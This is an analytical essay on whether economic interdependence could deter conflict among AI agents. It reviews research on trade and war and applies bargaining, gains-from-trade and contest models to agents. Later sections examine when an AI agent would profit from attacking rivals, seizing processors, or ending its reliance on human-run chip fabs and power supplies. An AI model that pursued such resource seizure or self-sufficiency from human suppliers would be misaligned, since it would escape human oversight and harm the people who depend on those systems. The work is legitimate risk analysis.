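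Fast agents could exchange thousands of offers in the time two people take to exchange two, which gives them more chances to find a deal. But an agent loses nothing by refusing for a millisecond, so the other side learns little from the refusal, and a fast surprise attack may be over before any third party can respond.

Goldstein also worries about how far a war would spread once it began. Limits on war often depend on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places, such as a coastline, that each side expects the other to respect. Humans and AIs may share few focal points, since an AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the AI sparing theirs. Two AI agents would be more alike, but they would have no history of respecting limits. A market that both use might provide such a limit, if each could see that the other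 was leaving the shared payment system alone.

### Could AI agents bind themselves?

States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements, but AI agents might be able to build one. Two rivals could jointly train a system to enforce their agreement, inspect it together, and give it control of the weapons or computers that either would need to break the deal. They could also keep parts of their own weights in joint custody. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which the United States and China agree to share resources before either knows who will dominate, and AI-enabled self-commitment and third parties help enforce the deal. The ability to commit seems to matter among people too. Abbink, Dong and Huang's *Preventive Wars* (2022) found fewer preventive wars in a laboratory bargaining game when the rising side could bind itself.

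Trade could make an agreement acceptable when the available checks are too weak to support it alone. Someone has to check the enforcer, since one side could have sabotaged its training, and a tool for detecting sabotage could itself be compromised. But the parties don't need certainty. Suppose peace would give A half the prize, war is worth 0.4 of the prize to it, and it would end up with nothing if B cheated. A should still accept the deal if the chance of cheating is below 20 per cent. If A also gains 0.05 of the prize from trade while the peace lasts, the limit rises to about 27 per cent.

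Human owners could still forbid their agents from handing over that kind of control. The parties' strength could also change so quickly that an enforcer would be obsolete before they finished testing it.

The power to commit can also cause wars. The risk in the worked example exists partly because A can make one demand and refuse to lower it. An agent that can rewrite itself could make such a refusal permanent, hoping that its rival will see this and give way. If two agents do this at the same time, each binding itself to accept no less than 0.6 of a prize worth 1, they will fight. The prospect of losing their trade would no longer stop them, because neither could change its demand.

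## Does trade reduce war between states?

If Morrow is right that theory can't settle whether trade makes war less likely, the answer has to come from evidence. Political scientists and economists have looked for the effect in the historical record since 1980 and have disagreed about what they found.

In most of their data, each observation is a pair of countries in one year, such as France and Italy in 1962, and the outcome is whether the two had a militarised dispute. The Correlates of War project, an academic database of armed conflict, grades these disputes from threats up to war, which it defines as fighting that kills at least 1,000 soldiers. By that definition states have fought fewer than 100 wars with each other since 1815, too few for reliable statistics, so researchers usually include milder clashes. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2007), in *Make Trade not War?*, counted 2,390 cases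 between 1950 and 2000 in which a pair of countries clashed in a given year. Of these, 453 involved war, 1,482 involved a lesser use of force, such as a blockade, and 455 were displays of force, such as a mobilisation. Trade could therefore reduce the number of clashes without much reducing the number of wars.

### Trading pairs and fighting pairs

Solomon Polachek's 1980 study is the usual starting point. It covered 30 countries from 1958 to 1967, using a database of hostile and friendly acts that included diplomatic protests as well as attacks. A doubling of trade between two countries was associated with about 20 per cent less hostility.

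John Oneal and Bruce Russett looked at militarised disputes instead, covering 1950 to 1985 in a 1997 article. *The Kantian Peace* (1999) extended their analysis back to 1885. Oneal and Russett divided the trade between two countries by each country's GDP and used the lower figure, reasoning that the less dependent country is freer to fight. Pairs with higher dependence had significantly fewer disputes, both during the Cold War and outside it.

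Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied 14,341 observations from 1870 to 1938, including 270 disputes and 14 wars. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, summarise her results as suggesting that low to moderate dependence may go with fewer conflicts, but high dependence can go with more. Her 2002 book also reported that trade and conflict rise together.

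Part of the disagreement comes from how the two sides measured dependence. Barbieri started from a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used trade with the partner as a share of GDP. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 100 and trade 2 with the world, including 1 with each other. They depend heavily on each other by Barbieri's measure, since each accounts for half of the other's trade, but that trade is only 1 per cent of GDP. Two countries with the same GDP that trade 60 with the world, including 6 with each other, would rank lower on Barbieri's measure and higher on Oneal and Russett's. The share of GDP is closer to what a country would lose if the trade stopped. Neither measure captures how easily the country could find another partner.

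Distance matters too, because neighbours both trade more and fight more. Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not control for it. In their data, the yearly risk of a clash was about 5 per cent for countries within 1,000 km of each other and 0.3 per cent for countries farther apart. Suppose those are the rates for pairs that trade little, and that heavy trade cuts the risk by a fifth at any distance. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the pairs that trade heavily are within 1,000 km of each other, but only 20 per cent of the pairs that trade little are. The average risk is then 3.2 per cent for heavy traders and 1.2 per cent for light traders. Anyone who ignored distance would conclude that trade more than doubles the risk, although in this example trade lowers the risk at every distance.

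In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) used data for 1950 to 1992 to reply to a later paper by Barbieri, and still found that trade reduces conflict. Her first study covered none of those years, so the reply doesn't settle whether trade had a different effect before 1939.

### Does peace come first?

Countries trade less when they fight. In *Make Trade Not War?*, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) estimate that trade between two countries falls more than 35 per cent below its normal level in the year they clash and takes about 17 years to recover. Trade may start to fall up to three years before the clash, though this result appeared with the United States as the benchmark but not with Switzerland. Trade and peace could therefore be correlated even if trade did not restrain any country from fighting.

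In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated two equations together, one for the effect of conflict on trade and one for the effect of trade on conflict. They found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hyung Min Kim and David Rousseau reached a similar result a year later. In *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010), Hegre, Oneal and Russett reanalysed the data behind both studies. One study had left distance out of the equation for conflict, and the other had not controlled adequately for the size of the countries. After correcting these problems, they found that trade reduced conflict and conflict also reduced trade.

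Hegre and colleagues also argue that if violence hurts commerce, leaders would be irrational to ignore that loss when deciding whether to fight. This argument is less persuasive than their statistics, because leaders can consider the lost trade and still find it small compared with what they could gain by fighting, or they can leave the loss to merchants who have no say in the decision.

The exchange did not end in agreement. Reuveny and Keshk (2013), in *Reconsidering trade and conflict simultaneity*, defended their model against its critics. Reuveny and Kang (2003), in *A Simultaneous‐Equations Model of Trade, Conflict, and Cooperation*, had earlier modelled each pair among the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Japan and West Germany separately, and found mixed effects both of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade. Hegre (2004), in *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict*,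 concluded that trade restrains conflict most clearly between countries of similar size, which may be one reason the average effect across all pairs is so hard to estimate.

An equation for conflict should clearly include distance, since armies have to reach each other, so on balance this evidence suggests that trade restrains conflict somewhat. But the result depends a good deal on which variables the researcher includes.

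Erik Gartzke suspects that trade is the wrong thing to measure. In the tests he published with Quan Li and Charles Boehmer in 2001, monetary and financial ties were usually significant, while the standard measures of trade were marginal or insignificant. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), he argued that open capital markets, economic development and similar foreign-policy interests account for most of the reduction in war. Investors can move their money out of a threatening country within days, and a developed economy gains less from conquering land than from buying what it needs. If he is right, trade is partly a proxy for these conditions, and a group of AI agents could trade a great deal without meeting any of them.

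### Why other partners weaken the restraint

World trade grew enormously in the late twentieth century without an obvious gain in peace. Martin and colleagues offer an explanation. In their model, two countries bargain over a dispute, and each knows more than the other about how it would fare in a war. War destroys a fraction λ of each side's productive labour and raises the cost of trading with the enemy by a fraction t. If it leaves the cost of trade with other countries unchanged, each side loses roughly this share of its welfare:

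cost = λ + λ(1 − M)/(s − 1) + t × b

Here b is the share of its income that a country spends on imports from its rival, M is the share it spends on imports from everyone else, and s measures how easily buyers can replace one product with another. The chance that the dispute escalates is 1 − (cost/V)², where V measures how much the two sides don't know about each other.

More trade with the rival raises the last term and makes war less attractive, while more trade with everyone else shrinks the middle term. War destroys goods that the two enemies make, and a country misses those goods less if it buys most of what it needs elsewhere.

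The table gives the results for λ = 0.1, t = 0.4, s = 6 and V = 0.2, assuming that all of a country's partners are equally important to it.

| Trade partners | Imports from the rival | Imports from everyone else | Cost of war | Chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 13.6% | 54% |
| 5, all trade doubled | 10% | 40% | 15.2% | 42% |
| 41 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.8% | 65% |
| 41, all trade doubled | 1% | 40% | 11.6% | 66% |

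In the model, doubling all trade makes war less likely when each country has five trading partners and slightly more likely when it has 41. With the numbers used here, the effect reverses once a country has more than 20 partners besides its rival. If the world splits into two blocs that have nobody else to trade with, more trade always lowers the chance of war between them. The model therefore implies that globalisation should produce more small wars but fewer world wars.

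To test this, Martin and colleagues used 223,788 observations from 1950 to 2000, comparing each pair of countries' risk of a clash with its trade four years earlier. For countries less than 1,000 km apart, they estimated the average risk in 2000 at 4.46 per cent. If trade between the two countries had stayed at its 1970 level, the risk would have been 4.81 per cent. If instead their trade with other countries had stayed at its 1970 level, it would have been 3.41 per cent. With both at their 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67 per cent, so three decades of globalisation raised the risk between neighbours by about a fifth. The effects were tiny for countries more than 2,000 km apart.

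The evidence that trade with the rest of the world raises the risk of conflict between two countries is stronger than the evidence that trade between them lowers it. The first effect appeared in nearly every version of the analysis. The second met only a weak statistical standard, and it disappeared when Martin and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries that have fought each other.

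They also looked for changes in trade that were unrelated to relations between the two countries in a pair, using Europe's tariff preferences for poor countries and the economic growth of third countries. In the 2007 draft, this method showed both effects clearly. But a third country's growth can also change who would help whom in a war, so it may affect conflict other than through trade.

Civil wars show a similar pattern. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Civil Wars and International Trade*, concluded that openness to trade may deter the most severe civil wars, because they destroy the most trade. They also concluded that openness may raise the risk of smaller civil wars, because foreign trade can replace the domestic trade a country loses.

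### Partners who would join the defence

Other partners might also protect a country, if they would fight for it. Jackson and Nei model countries that form alliances, each of which costs a little to maintain. A group of countries with a common ally attacks whenever it is strong enough to win. They call a network of alliances stable if no attack would succeed, no new alliance would make one succeed, and no country could drop an alliance without exposing itself. They prove that with three or more countries, no network with any alliances is stable, whatever the countries' relative strengths. A country that would be safe even after its enemies gained another ally has more protection than it needs, so it can save money by dropping an alliance.

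Trade changes this by giving countries a reason to keep alliances they don't need for defence, and by giving an ally something to lose if it joins an attack. In a simplified version of the model, countries are equal and each has ten trading partners. If the spoils of war are small compared with the value of a trading partner, many networks are stable when attackers need about 22 per cent more strength than defenders to win. If the spoils might tempt a country's own partners, stability requires a larger defensive advantage, about 83 per cent where no two countries share more than three partners.

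The historical trends fit the model. Jackson and Nei calculate that the average pair of countries fought 0.00056 wars a year from 1820 to 1959 and less than a tenth as many from 1960 to 2000. The average country had 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 afterwards, and the chance that an alliance survived for five years rose from 70 to 95 per cent. The volume of trade follows peace less closely than the number of trading partners does, since exports were as large a share of the world economy in 1913 as in 1973. According to Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade*, the average country had about three trading partners in 1870 and later had between 17 and 34, depending on the definition.

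Nuclear weapons, wealth and democracy spread over the same period, and any of them could explain the decline in war. Jackson and Nei reply that nuclear weapons cannot stabilise a dense network of alliances without trade. They prove this only within their model, and nuclear deterrence may have prevented wars without stabilising alliances in their sense. In their regressions for 1950 to 2000, each additional trading partner was associated with about 8 per cent lower odds of being at war, but the estimate became too uncertain to rely on once they allowed for fixed differences between countries.

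Extra partners make a country freer to fight in one model and harder to attack in the other. Both effects could occur at once, and which was stronger would depend on whether the partners would take sides. An AI agent with a hundred suppliers would be safer if those suppliers refused to deal with anyone who attacked it. If they sold to the winner as readily as to the victim, having many suppliers would only make it easier for the agent to break with any one of them.

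### Port towns and Israeli voters

Studies within countries come closer to isolating a cause. Saumitra Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) compares towns in South Asia. Muslims had an advantage in medieval Indian Ocean shipping, so Hindus and Muslims in the trading ports offered each other services that neither could easily replace. Between 1850 and 1950, two centuries after Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of overseas trade, those former ports were still five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than other towns, even though their populations were more mixed.

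Since the original gains from trade had long gone, the fear of losing them can't explain the calm. Jha credits local institutions that developed to support trade between the two groups and outlasted it. Medieval merchants did not choose their ports at random, so some other feature of these towns may have helped. Still, the result suggests that interdependence can have lasting effects if it continues long enough for people to build organisations around it.

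In an experiment published in 2019, Jha and Moses Shayo randomly chose some Israeli voters to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before the 2015 election, and paid them to trade actively for up to seven weeks. They sent no political messages. The traders' votes shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process, and they became more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects in the end, which suggests that the traders learned about the cost of conflict in general and were not just protecting a stake in the other side.

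This is good evidence that a financial stake can change how people think about conflict. But it covers votes and attitudes, and a government may go to war regardless of what its voters have learned. The mechanism also works only on people who had not fully considered the losses from conflict beforehand. A calculating AI agent would already have included market losses in its estimate, so it would learn nothing from owning a few shares.

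### 1914 and 2022

The First World War is the standard objection to the claim that trade reduces war. Exports made up about 12 per cent of world output in 1913, the highest share up to then, and the following year some of the closest trading partners in Europe went to war. In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu replied that the war began in eastern Europe, among powers with weaker economic ties, and that alliances then drew in the powers that traded most. Those powers had settled several earlier crises without fighting. Jackson and Nei similarly write that interlocking trade was not yet sufficient to prevent the war, while Dale Copeland emphasises Germany's expectations about its future trade.

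Gartzke and Lupu's account fits the sequence of events in July 1914, but they concede that trade could not stop a local war from spreading. This is also a problem for Martin and colleagues' model, which implies that trade should be most useful against a war between two large coalitions. The claim that interdependence was "not yet sufficient" is a weaker reply, because a defender could say the same after any war. Large statistical samples don't help much because the First World War appears in them as a small number of country pairs, each of which may carry no more weight than a pair that mobilised troops and then stood down.

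Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is a harder case for the thesis that trade reduces war than its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because the two economies were still closely tied in 2014. Russia bought about a quarter of Ukraine's goods exports in 2013 and only about a twentieth in 2021. Most of that decline came after the seizure, which suggests that conflict reduced trade, as Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny would expect.

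Russia also put its trade with the rest of Europe at risk. It supplied more than 40 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and relied on the revenue. Defenders of the commercial peace can answer that Moscow expected a short war and sanctions as mild as those of 2014, so it did not expect to lose much. They can also point out that Russia and its European customers never fought each other directly.

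The point about expectations is plausible, but it narrows the thesis. Trade restrains an attacker only if the attacker expects its partners to cut it off despite their own losses, and Europe's need for gas gave Russia good reason to doubt that. Russia then sold much of its oil to India and China instead, the kind of substitution that Martin and colleagues describe.

### How much carries over to AI agents?

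In the table's first row, destroyed labour and the goods it would have produced account for 11.6 of the 13.6 points of the cost of war. States could not replace that labour by copying themselves, but an AI agent that could restore lost copies from a backup might lose only a tenth as much. Lost trade would then make up a larger share of the cost of war, nearly two-thirds, but the total would fall to about 3.2 per cent.

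The states in these studies also rarely became self-sufficient. Even the most closed economies needed some fuel, metals or machinery from abroad, so there are few historical cases of a state that would have lost almost nothing by stopping trade. We can't learn from them how a party with so little to lose behaves when it has a rival worth attacking.

Populations suffered the losses from these wars, and they had some ways of making leaders notice, through votes, taxes and revolts. Martin and colleagues assume that leaders care about the welfare of an average citizen. Many governments care less than that, but the assumption might be closer to the truth for an AI agent acting on its own account, because it would bear its own losses. If an agent worked for a firm, its owner could bear the losses instead, and might not learn of the fight until it was over.

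Distance also restrained states. Trade had its largest effects on neighbours, both in raising and in lowering the risk of conflict, because neighbours have the most to quarrel about and can attack each other most easily. AI agents on the same network can reach each other from anywhere, so the figures for countries within 1,000 km are probably more relevant to them. For those countries, the growth of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the risk of conflict.

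## How much would AI agents lose if they stopped trading?

The fear of losing trade can restrain an agent only as much as the trade is worth to it. Economists have a simple way to estimate that value for countries. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a large class of trade models it depends on only two numbers:

gains from trade = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

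λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own output. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between imports and domestic goods when the cost of trade changes. If ε is 5, a 1 per cent rise in that cost cuts imports by about 5 per cent relative to domestic purchases. The result is the share of real income that the country would lose if all its trade stopped.

In 2000, about 7 per cent of US spending went to imports, so λ was 0.93. Published estimates of ε range from 5 to 10, which implies a loss of 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of income. The table also includes countries that rely more on imports, and a column for goods that are hard to replace.

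| Share spent on own output (λ) | Loss if ε = 1 | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 7.0% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 80.0% | 27.5% | 14.9% |

The more readily buyers switch to domestic goods as the cost of importing rises, the closer in quality they must think those goods are to imports, and the less they lose when the imports stop.

In the bargaining example with one demand, the risk of war without trade was 37.5 per cent. Suppose the disputed prize is worth a year's income to each agent and a war would stop their trade for a year. The risk falls only to about 34 per cent if each agent would lose 1.4 per cent of its income, but it falls to zero if each would lose 27.5 per cent.

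The formula rests on strong assumptions. Buyers want some of every product and substitute between products at a constant rate. Labour is the only factor of production and can't move between countries. Costs rise in line with output, apart from fixed costs, and firms either have no market power or each have a monopoly over one product among many. Each country's exports equal its imports in value, profits are a constant share of revenue, and the elasticity, ε, stays the same however little trade is left. That last assumption is the most doubtful in a complete breakdown, because economists estimate ε from ongoing trade. The formula also leaves out damage from fighting and the time a country would need to adjust.

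For AI agents, the single factor might be computing time. But agents can rent computing time to each other, and the models rule out trade in the factor.

### A few inputs account for most of the loss

A single elasticity can hide the inputs that matter most. *Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa, 2012) argues that imports in the average industry matter little, while those in a few industries are critical to the whole economy. Using one elasticity for all of each country's trade, Ossa found that trade in 2007 had raised real income in the 50 largest economies by an average of 16.5 per cent above its level in isolation. With a separate elasticity for each of about 250 industries, the figure rose to 48.6 per cent. It reached 55.9 per cent once he allowed for goods that countries barely trade and for the inputs that firms buy from one another. Losing that 55.9 per cent gain would cut current income,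 the baseline in the first formula, by about 36 per cent.

The difference comes from how the elasticities are averaged. Suppose an agent spends 90 per cent of its budget on ordinary inputs with an elasticity of 9 and 10 per cent on a critical input with an elasticity of 0.5, and that it makes half of each for itself. The average elasticity is 8.15, which implies a loss of 8 per cent. But the correct exponent is the average of 1/ε, which is 0.3 and gives a loss of 19 per cent. The critical input contributes two-thirds of that exponent.

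If the agent makes none of the critical input, λ for that input is zero and the formula gives a loss of 100 per cent. In practice the agent might find some inefficient way to make it. An input also matters more when other inputs require it. Ossa's calculation includes these indirect uses, and nearly everything an AI agent buys or makes requires chips, directly or indirectly.

### What would advanced agents still need from each other?

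*The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa and Redding, 2026) describes trade as a technology that turns what a country produces into what it consumes. Trade is useful mainly when the partners' relative costs differ, so for two AI agents to keep gaining much from it, something would have to keep their relative costs different.

Differences in skill may not give AI agents a lasting reason to trade. People's skills stay different because training takes years and each person has time for only a few occupations. A general agent that could learn any task would stop buying a service once learning to do it cost less. Agents' skills might differ for a while because one had better data or methods, but two agents that can learn everything should end up with similar skills.

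People also lose skills they stop using, which makes them more dependent on whoever took over the work. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who can do each task himself or hand it to an AI. In its illustrative numbers, an unskilled worker has a 30 per cent chance of becoming skilled if he does a training task himself, and no chance if he hands it over. An AI agent could save a copy of itself before it started buying a service, so after ten years of trade it could still do the work as well as it could at the start.

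An agent that could copy itself could also divide labour among its copies. Adam Smith observed that a village is too small to keep a porter in work, so porters live in large towns. Such an agent could support its own specialists, much as a large town does. It could train one copy in contract law and another in chemistry, then run as many of each as it had work for. If the copies shared a goal, the agent would also avoid having to bargain with outsiders and check what they delivered.

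Specialised training could still give agents a reason to trade, because each specialist needs training only once. Suppose two agents both need legal and chemical work, and training a specialist costs 100. Each would spend 200 to train both specialists, but only 100 if it trained one and they sold each other the services. If the trade later stopped, each could train the missing specialist for another 100. Each would therefore lose at most about 100, plus any losses from the delay, and the total would shrink as training got cheaper.

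Agents can't duplicate a chip factory by copying a file. If two agents share one, each pays half its fixed cost, and such economies of scale can make trade worthwhile even between identical agents. In the models that Arkolakis and colleagues examined, the total loss from ending trade is the same whether trade comes from scale, variety or skill, provided λ and ε are the same. An economist could therefore estimate what two agents would lose today without knowing why they trade. The estimate would be out of date as soon as one of them learned to supply itself, because λ would change.

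It is less certain that AI agents would benefit from variety. Consumers in these trade models always want some of every producer's product, but an agent with one narrow goal might not. It could still want different inputs. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so an unrelated agent may be better than another copy at finding errors in an agent's work. An agent could train a different model to do the checking, but if it used the same data and methods, the two might still share many blind spots.

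Differences in location and resources last longest. An agent with solar panels in Chile has spare power when it is night in Mongolia, so it and an agent there could take turns running each other's work even if they were otherwise identical. This would save them at most what they would otherwise spend on batteries or other power at night. Copper deposits and sites for hydroelectric dams are harder to replace, and a power station takes years to build however clever its designer is. Advanced agents may therefore trade mostly in energy, materials and machines, which are also the things most worth taking by force.

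AI agents may also trade less than would benefit them jointly. Ossa and Redding explain that a country large enough to affect world prices can gain from a tariff, because buying less pushes down the price its suppliers receive. If nobody retaliates, the best rate is 1 divided by the elasticity of foreign supply, so an elasticity of 2 gives a tariff of 50 per cent. When every large country does this, all of them can end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An agent that bought most of the world's supply of some mineral would have the same incentive to buy less, and the trade it gave up would no longer help restrain conflict.

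### A model in which strong agents are useless to weak ones

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a starker conclusion by modeling economies in which several AI agents pass a fixed stock of money among themselves. Each period, every agent spends all its money. Money an agent spends on its own production comes straight back to it, while money it spends on another agent returns only if someone else buys from it. Each agent chooses the fixed spending pattern that gives it the most utility per period in the long run.

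Suppose two agents each start with half the money. Each gets 1 unit of utility from a dollar it spends producing for itself and 3 units from a dollar it spends buying from the other.

| Spending pattern | Utility per period for each agent |
|---|---|
| Each spends everything on itself | 0.5 |
| Each spends half on the other | 1.0 |
| Each spends everything on the other | 1.5 |

All three patterns are equilibria, meaning neither agent can do better by changing only its own spending. If one agent halved its purchases under full trade, it would end up with two-thirds of the money but get only 2 units per dollar, so its total would fall from 1.5 to 1.33.

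Now suppose buying from the other brings 1.9 units per dollar instead of 3. Full trade would give each agent 0.95, almost twice what it gets alone. But if one agent cut its purchases by half while the other kept buying as before, the first would receive 0.97, because it would hold more of the money. Both agents have this incentive, so the only equilibrium is no trade. Cai and colleagues prove that two agents trade in equilibrium only if trading at least doubles each one's utility per dollar. An agent can spend a dollar on itself in every period, but a dollar it pays to the other comes back at best every second period, so each purchase from the other must be worth at least twice as much.

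No trade is always an equilibrium, even when trading could triple both agents' utility, because an agent that buys while the other does not never earns its money back. If a conflict ended full trade between two agents, trade might not restart when the fighting stopped. Each agent would then lose 1.0 utility per period indefinitely, far more than it would lose from a temporary break in trade.

The paper's title refers to a result that appears with more agents. Suppose there are two strong agents and two weak ones, and any buyer gets more per dollar from a strong seller than from a weak one. The strong agents never buy from the weak ones because they get more by buying from each other. A weak agent that bought from a strong one would therefore lose its money for good. In equilibrium, each pair trades only within itself, and the strong agents contribute nothing to the weak ones. Two groups like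 these would have no trade to lose by fighting, and the strong group might win easily.

Yang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Cai's paper, give an example with two people, one AI and a single unit of wealth. The first person gets a payoff of 100 by buying from the AI but only 5 by buying from the second person. The second gets 80 from the AI and 100 from the first person. The AI always does best by spending on itself, so if the first person buys from it, he gets 100 once and never has money again. If the two people buy only from each other, he gets 5 every second period. With a discount factor γ, that is worth 5/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. At 0.9 it is worth about 26, so he buys from the AI.

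The same calculation applies if two weaker AI agents replace the people. They might trade every minute, and hardly any agent would discount a payoff by 2.5 per cent for a one-minute delay. Fast agents would therefore meet the condition more easily than people who trade once a year, so weaker agents might be more likely to stay out of a stronger agent's market.

These models leave out the main way a weak seller finds customers, which is to lower its price. They fix utility per dollar and have each agent sell only one kind of product. In the example of hamburgers and cat videos, the person is worse at making both but can sell a video for less than the AI would spend making it. The AI then gets more for its money by buying from the person, which the assumption about strong and weak sellers rules out. In Yang's example, an agent without money also can't do any work for itself, although a lack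 of money doesn't normally prevent that.

The conclusion would hold if a weak agent could not charge a competitive price and still cover its running costs. Suppose a weak agent uses ten units of electricity on a task that a strong agent can do with one. Nobody will pay the weak agent more than about the price of one unit, so it loses money on every task. Comparative advantage shows who should do which work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work covers the worker's running costs. A weak agent that owned a power station could still sell the electricity, but the strong agent would then need the power station and not the agent that owned it.

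### What an AI agent can't yet supply for itself

No AI agent today can meet its own physical needs. Every agent runs on processors that others designed and made, in a building that people maintain, and usually on electricity from a public grid. To become self-sufficient, an agent would have to replace all of these, and some would be much harder to replace than others.

Electricity is the most urgent need, because without it the agent stops at once. Some data centres have their own gas turbines or solar panels, so an agent could leave the grid if it controlled enough of them. It would still need fuel or stored energy for the night, and eventually replacement turbines or panels.

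The data centre itself would last longer, but only with upkeep. Technicians replace failed processors, cables, pumps and fans. An agent that wanted to do without technicians would need robots to make these repairs and other machines to repair those robots, however good it was at writing software.

Chips would be the hardest to replace. Most advanced AI processors come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC prints circuits using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML needs mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Even an agent with a complete set of designs would still have to build the factories, make the machines and purify the materials.

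Chips also last for years, so an agent that could no longer buy them would lose computing power slowly. If a tenth of its processors failed every year and it could not replace them, it would still have 59 per cent after five years. An agent that cares little about the future might give this loss almost no weight when deciding whether to fight, and one that had stockpiled spares could delay the loss further. An agent that would lose its power supply within the hour has a much stronger reason to keep the peace, even if it spends less on electricity than on chips.

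At present, though, human firms supply nearly all these things. Two AI agents that attacked each other could both keep buying chips and electricity from the same companies. Their need for physical supplies would restrain them only if those companies refused to serve an attacker, or if the fighting threatened a data centre or power line they both used.

AI agents would probably lose much less if they stopped trading with each other. An agent that spends 10 per cent of its budget on services from other agents, with an elasticity of 10 because many sellers compete, would lose about 1 per cent of its income. The loss could be much larger if agents came to run the power stations and chip factories, since they would then depend on each other as firms do now. It would fall again if each agent became able to build its own, so trade may restrain AI agents most between those two stages.

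## When does taking pay better than trading?

An agent that would lose little by giving up trade may still decide against robbery, because robbery costs something and can fail. The decision comes down to two totals. Suppose trade brings an agent g in every period, starting now. With a discount factor of δ, that stream is worth g/(1 − δ). An attack would succeed with probability p and then bring in h per period, where h counts only what the attacker can hold on to and use. If the fighting costs c, the attack is worth

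p × h/(1 − δ) − c

and trade pays better if

g > p × h − (1 − δ) × c.

Suppose g = 10, p = 0.5, h = 30 and c = 60. With a discount factor of 0.9, trade is worth 100 and an attack is worth 90, so the agent trades. With a factor of 0.95, trade is worth 200 and an attack is worth 240, so the agent attacks. The more patient agent attacks because it bears the loss from fighting only once and expects to enjoy the proceeds for longer.

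A stronger agent that prefers attacking to trading may still not attack, because its target may give up resources to avoid a fight, as in Fearon's bargaining model. Comparing the gains from taking and trading therefore predicts who will end up with the resources better than it predicts whether anyone will fight over them.

### What agents spend on fighting

Each side can raise its chance of success by putting more resources into attack and defence. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) studied parties that divide their resources between production and fighting, with no authority above them. He had in mind cases as varied as Chicago's Prohibition gangs, claim jumpers in the California gold rush and animals that defend territories.

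*The Paradox of Power*, an online exposition of Hirshleifer's ideas, gives A's share of the prize as

f1^m/(f1^m + f2^m)

where f1 is what A spends on fighting and f2 is what B spends. The share can be either A's chance of winning everything or the fraction it ends up with, as Hirshleifer pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. The exponent m is the decisiveness of conflict, meaning how strongly an advantage in spending turns into an advantage in results.

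Suppose two agents each have one unit of resources and fight over everything they produce. If both spend f on fighting, their joint output is 2(1 − f). An agent that shifts slightly more into fighting gains m(1 − f)/2f per unit shifted, because its share of that output rises. Here m measures how strongly extra fighting raises an agent's share. The agent also loses half a unit of output per unit shifted, because it would have kept half of what it no longer produces. The gain and the loss are equal when f = m/(1 + m), which is a third of each agent's resources at m = 0.5 and half at m = 1. Neither agent gains from this spending, because they still split the output equally.

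Agents may instead fight over the resources themselves, as they do in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*. In that case, a larger share today also lets an agent fight more tomorrow. If both agents expect this, each puts m/(2 − m) into fighting.

| Decisiveness (m) | Share won by an agent that outspends its rival two to one | Spent on fighting, if output is at stake | Spent on fighting, if resources are at stake |
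|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% | 20% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 100% |

High decisiveness also makes a balance of power unstable. Suppose A starts with 20 per cent more resources than B, both always spend the same fraction on fighting, and each round's result sets the resources for the next. Each round then raises the ratio of A's resources to B's to the power m. At m = 0.5 the ratio falls from 1.2 to about 1.10 and then 1.05, so A's lead fades. At m = 2 it rises to 1.44, then 2.07, 4.30 and 18.5, so after four rounds A holds 95 per cent of the resources.

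Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a formless scramble or to something more organised, such as a hierarchy. Income could fall below that minimum while decisiveness is still low enough. If each of two AI agents needs 60 per cent of its resources for power and repairs, both survive at m = 0.5, but both run short at m = 0.75 in the contest over output.

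The poorer party can do surprisingly well when decisiveness is low. Suppose m = 1, output is at stake, A has two units of resources and B has one. Each spends 0.75 on fighting, which is most of B's resources but well under half of A's. They split the remaining output equally, so each ends with 0.75, whereas in peace A could have produced 2 and B could have produced 1. Hirshleifer called this kind of result the paradox of power. A strong agent in such a world has good reason to want secure property, perhaps more than the weak one does.

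### What would make conflict decisive among AI agents?

Nobody has measured m for AI agents, but some features of software suggest a higher value. Copies of one system share its flaws, so an attacker that finds a flaw first can use it against every copy. A small lead in the search could then decide the contest. Captured processors can start working for the attacker within minutes, whereas a captured province takes months to supply soldiers. An attack at machine speed may also finish before the victim can move resources into defence.

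Encryption favors the defender. An attacker with ten times the victim's computing power is still nowhere near guessing a well-chosen key, so most of its advantage is wasted. Offline backups, different software at different sites and physically scattered hardware also prevent a single successful attack from giving the attacker everything.

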